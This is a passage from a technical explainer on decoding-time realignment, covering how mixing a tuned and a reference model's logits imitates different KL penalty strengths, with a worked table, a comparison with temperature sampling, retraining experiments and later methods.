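$$\pi^*_{\beta/m}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^{m}.$$

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* applies this to one token at a time. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The method runs both the tuned and reference models and mixes their logits, with weight m on the tuned model and 1 − m on the reference. Setting m to 0 gives the reference model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model, while values above 1 approximate a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

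Lowering the sampling temperature isn't equivalent to lowering β, because a temperature of T raises π_ref as well as exp(r/β) to the power 1/T. The next table compares the two adjustments for the three answers, starting from the optimum at β = 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Tuned model, β = 0.5 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Tuned model sampled at T = 0.5 | 44% | 56% | 0.5% |
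| Logits mixed with m = 2 (β = 0.25) | 21% | 63% | 16% |

Halving β more than triples the probability of the best answer, C, whereas halving the sampling temperature cuts it by a factor of ten. The reference model makes A 70 times as likely as C, and sampling at T = 0.5 squares that ratio to 4,900. It also squares the factor by which the reward raises C relative to A, but the result is still too small to offset the 4,900.

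Mixing is exact in this example because each answer is a single choice. It works token by token, so it is only approximate for longer responses, and the researchers therefore compared it with retraining. They trained a model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and used mixing to imitate strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the results for the mixed models generally agreed with those for models retrained at the same strengths. With both methods, 0.1 appeared to be too strong.

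Large values of m are riskier. When asked how to make a fake credit card, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model gave instructions at m = 0 and refused firmly at m = 1. At m = 10 it still refused, but words began to run together. The formula also holds only if training reached the optimum. Otherwise, mixing amplifies the training errors along with the effect of the reward, so an error of 0.5 in a log-ratio becomes 5 at m = 10.

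Mixing runs two models, so it doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. The researchers suggest using mixing to find promising penalty strengths and then retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixture, so generating text takes no extra time or memory.

The same formula can guide the choice of β during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to estimate the policy at slightly lower and higher values of β. It then keeps, lowers or raises β for each pair of responses and carries the batch's average β to the next step. This replaces a sweep with many local comparisons, but they rely on the current policy being close to the optimum for its β, which is least likely early in training.
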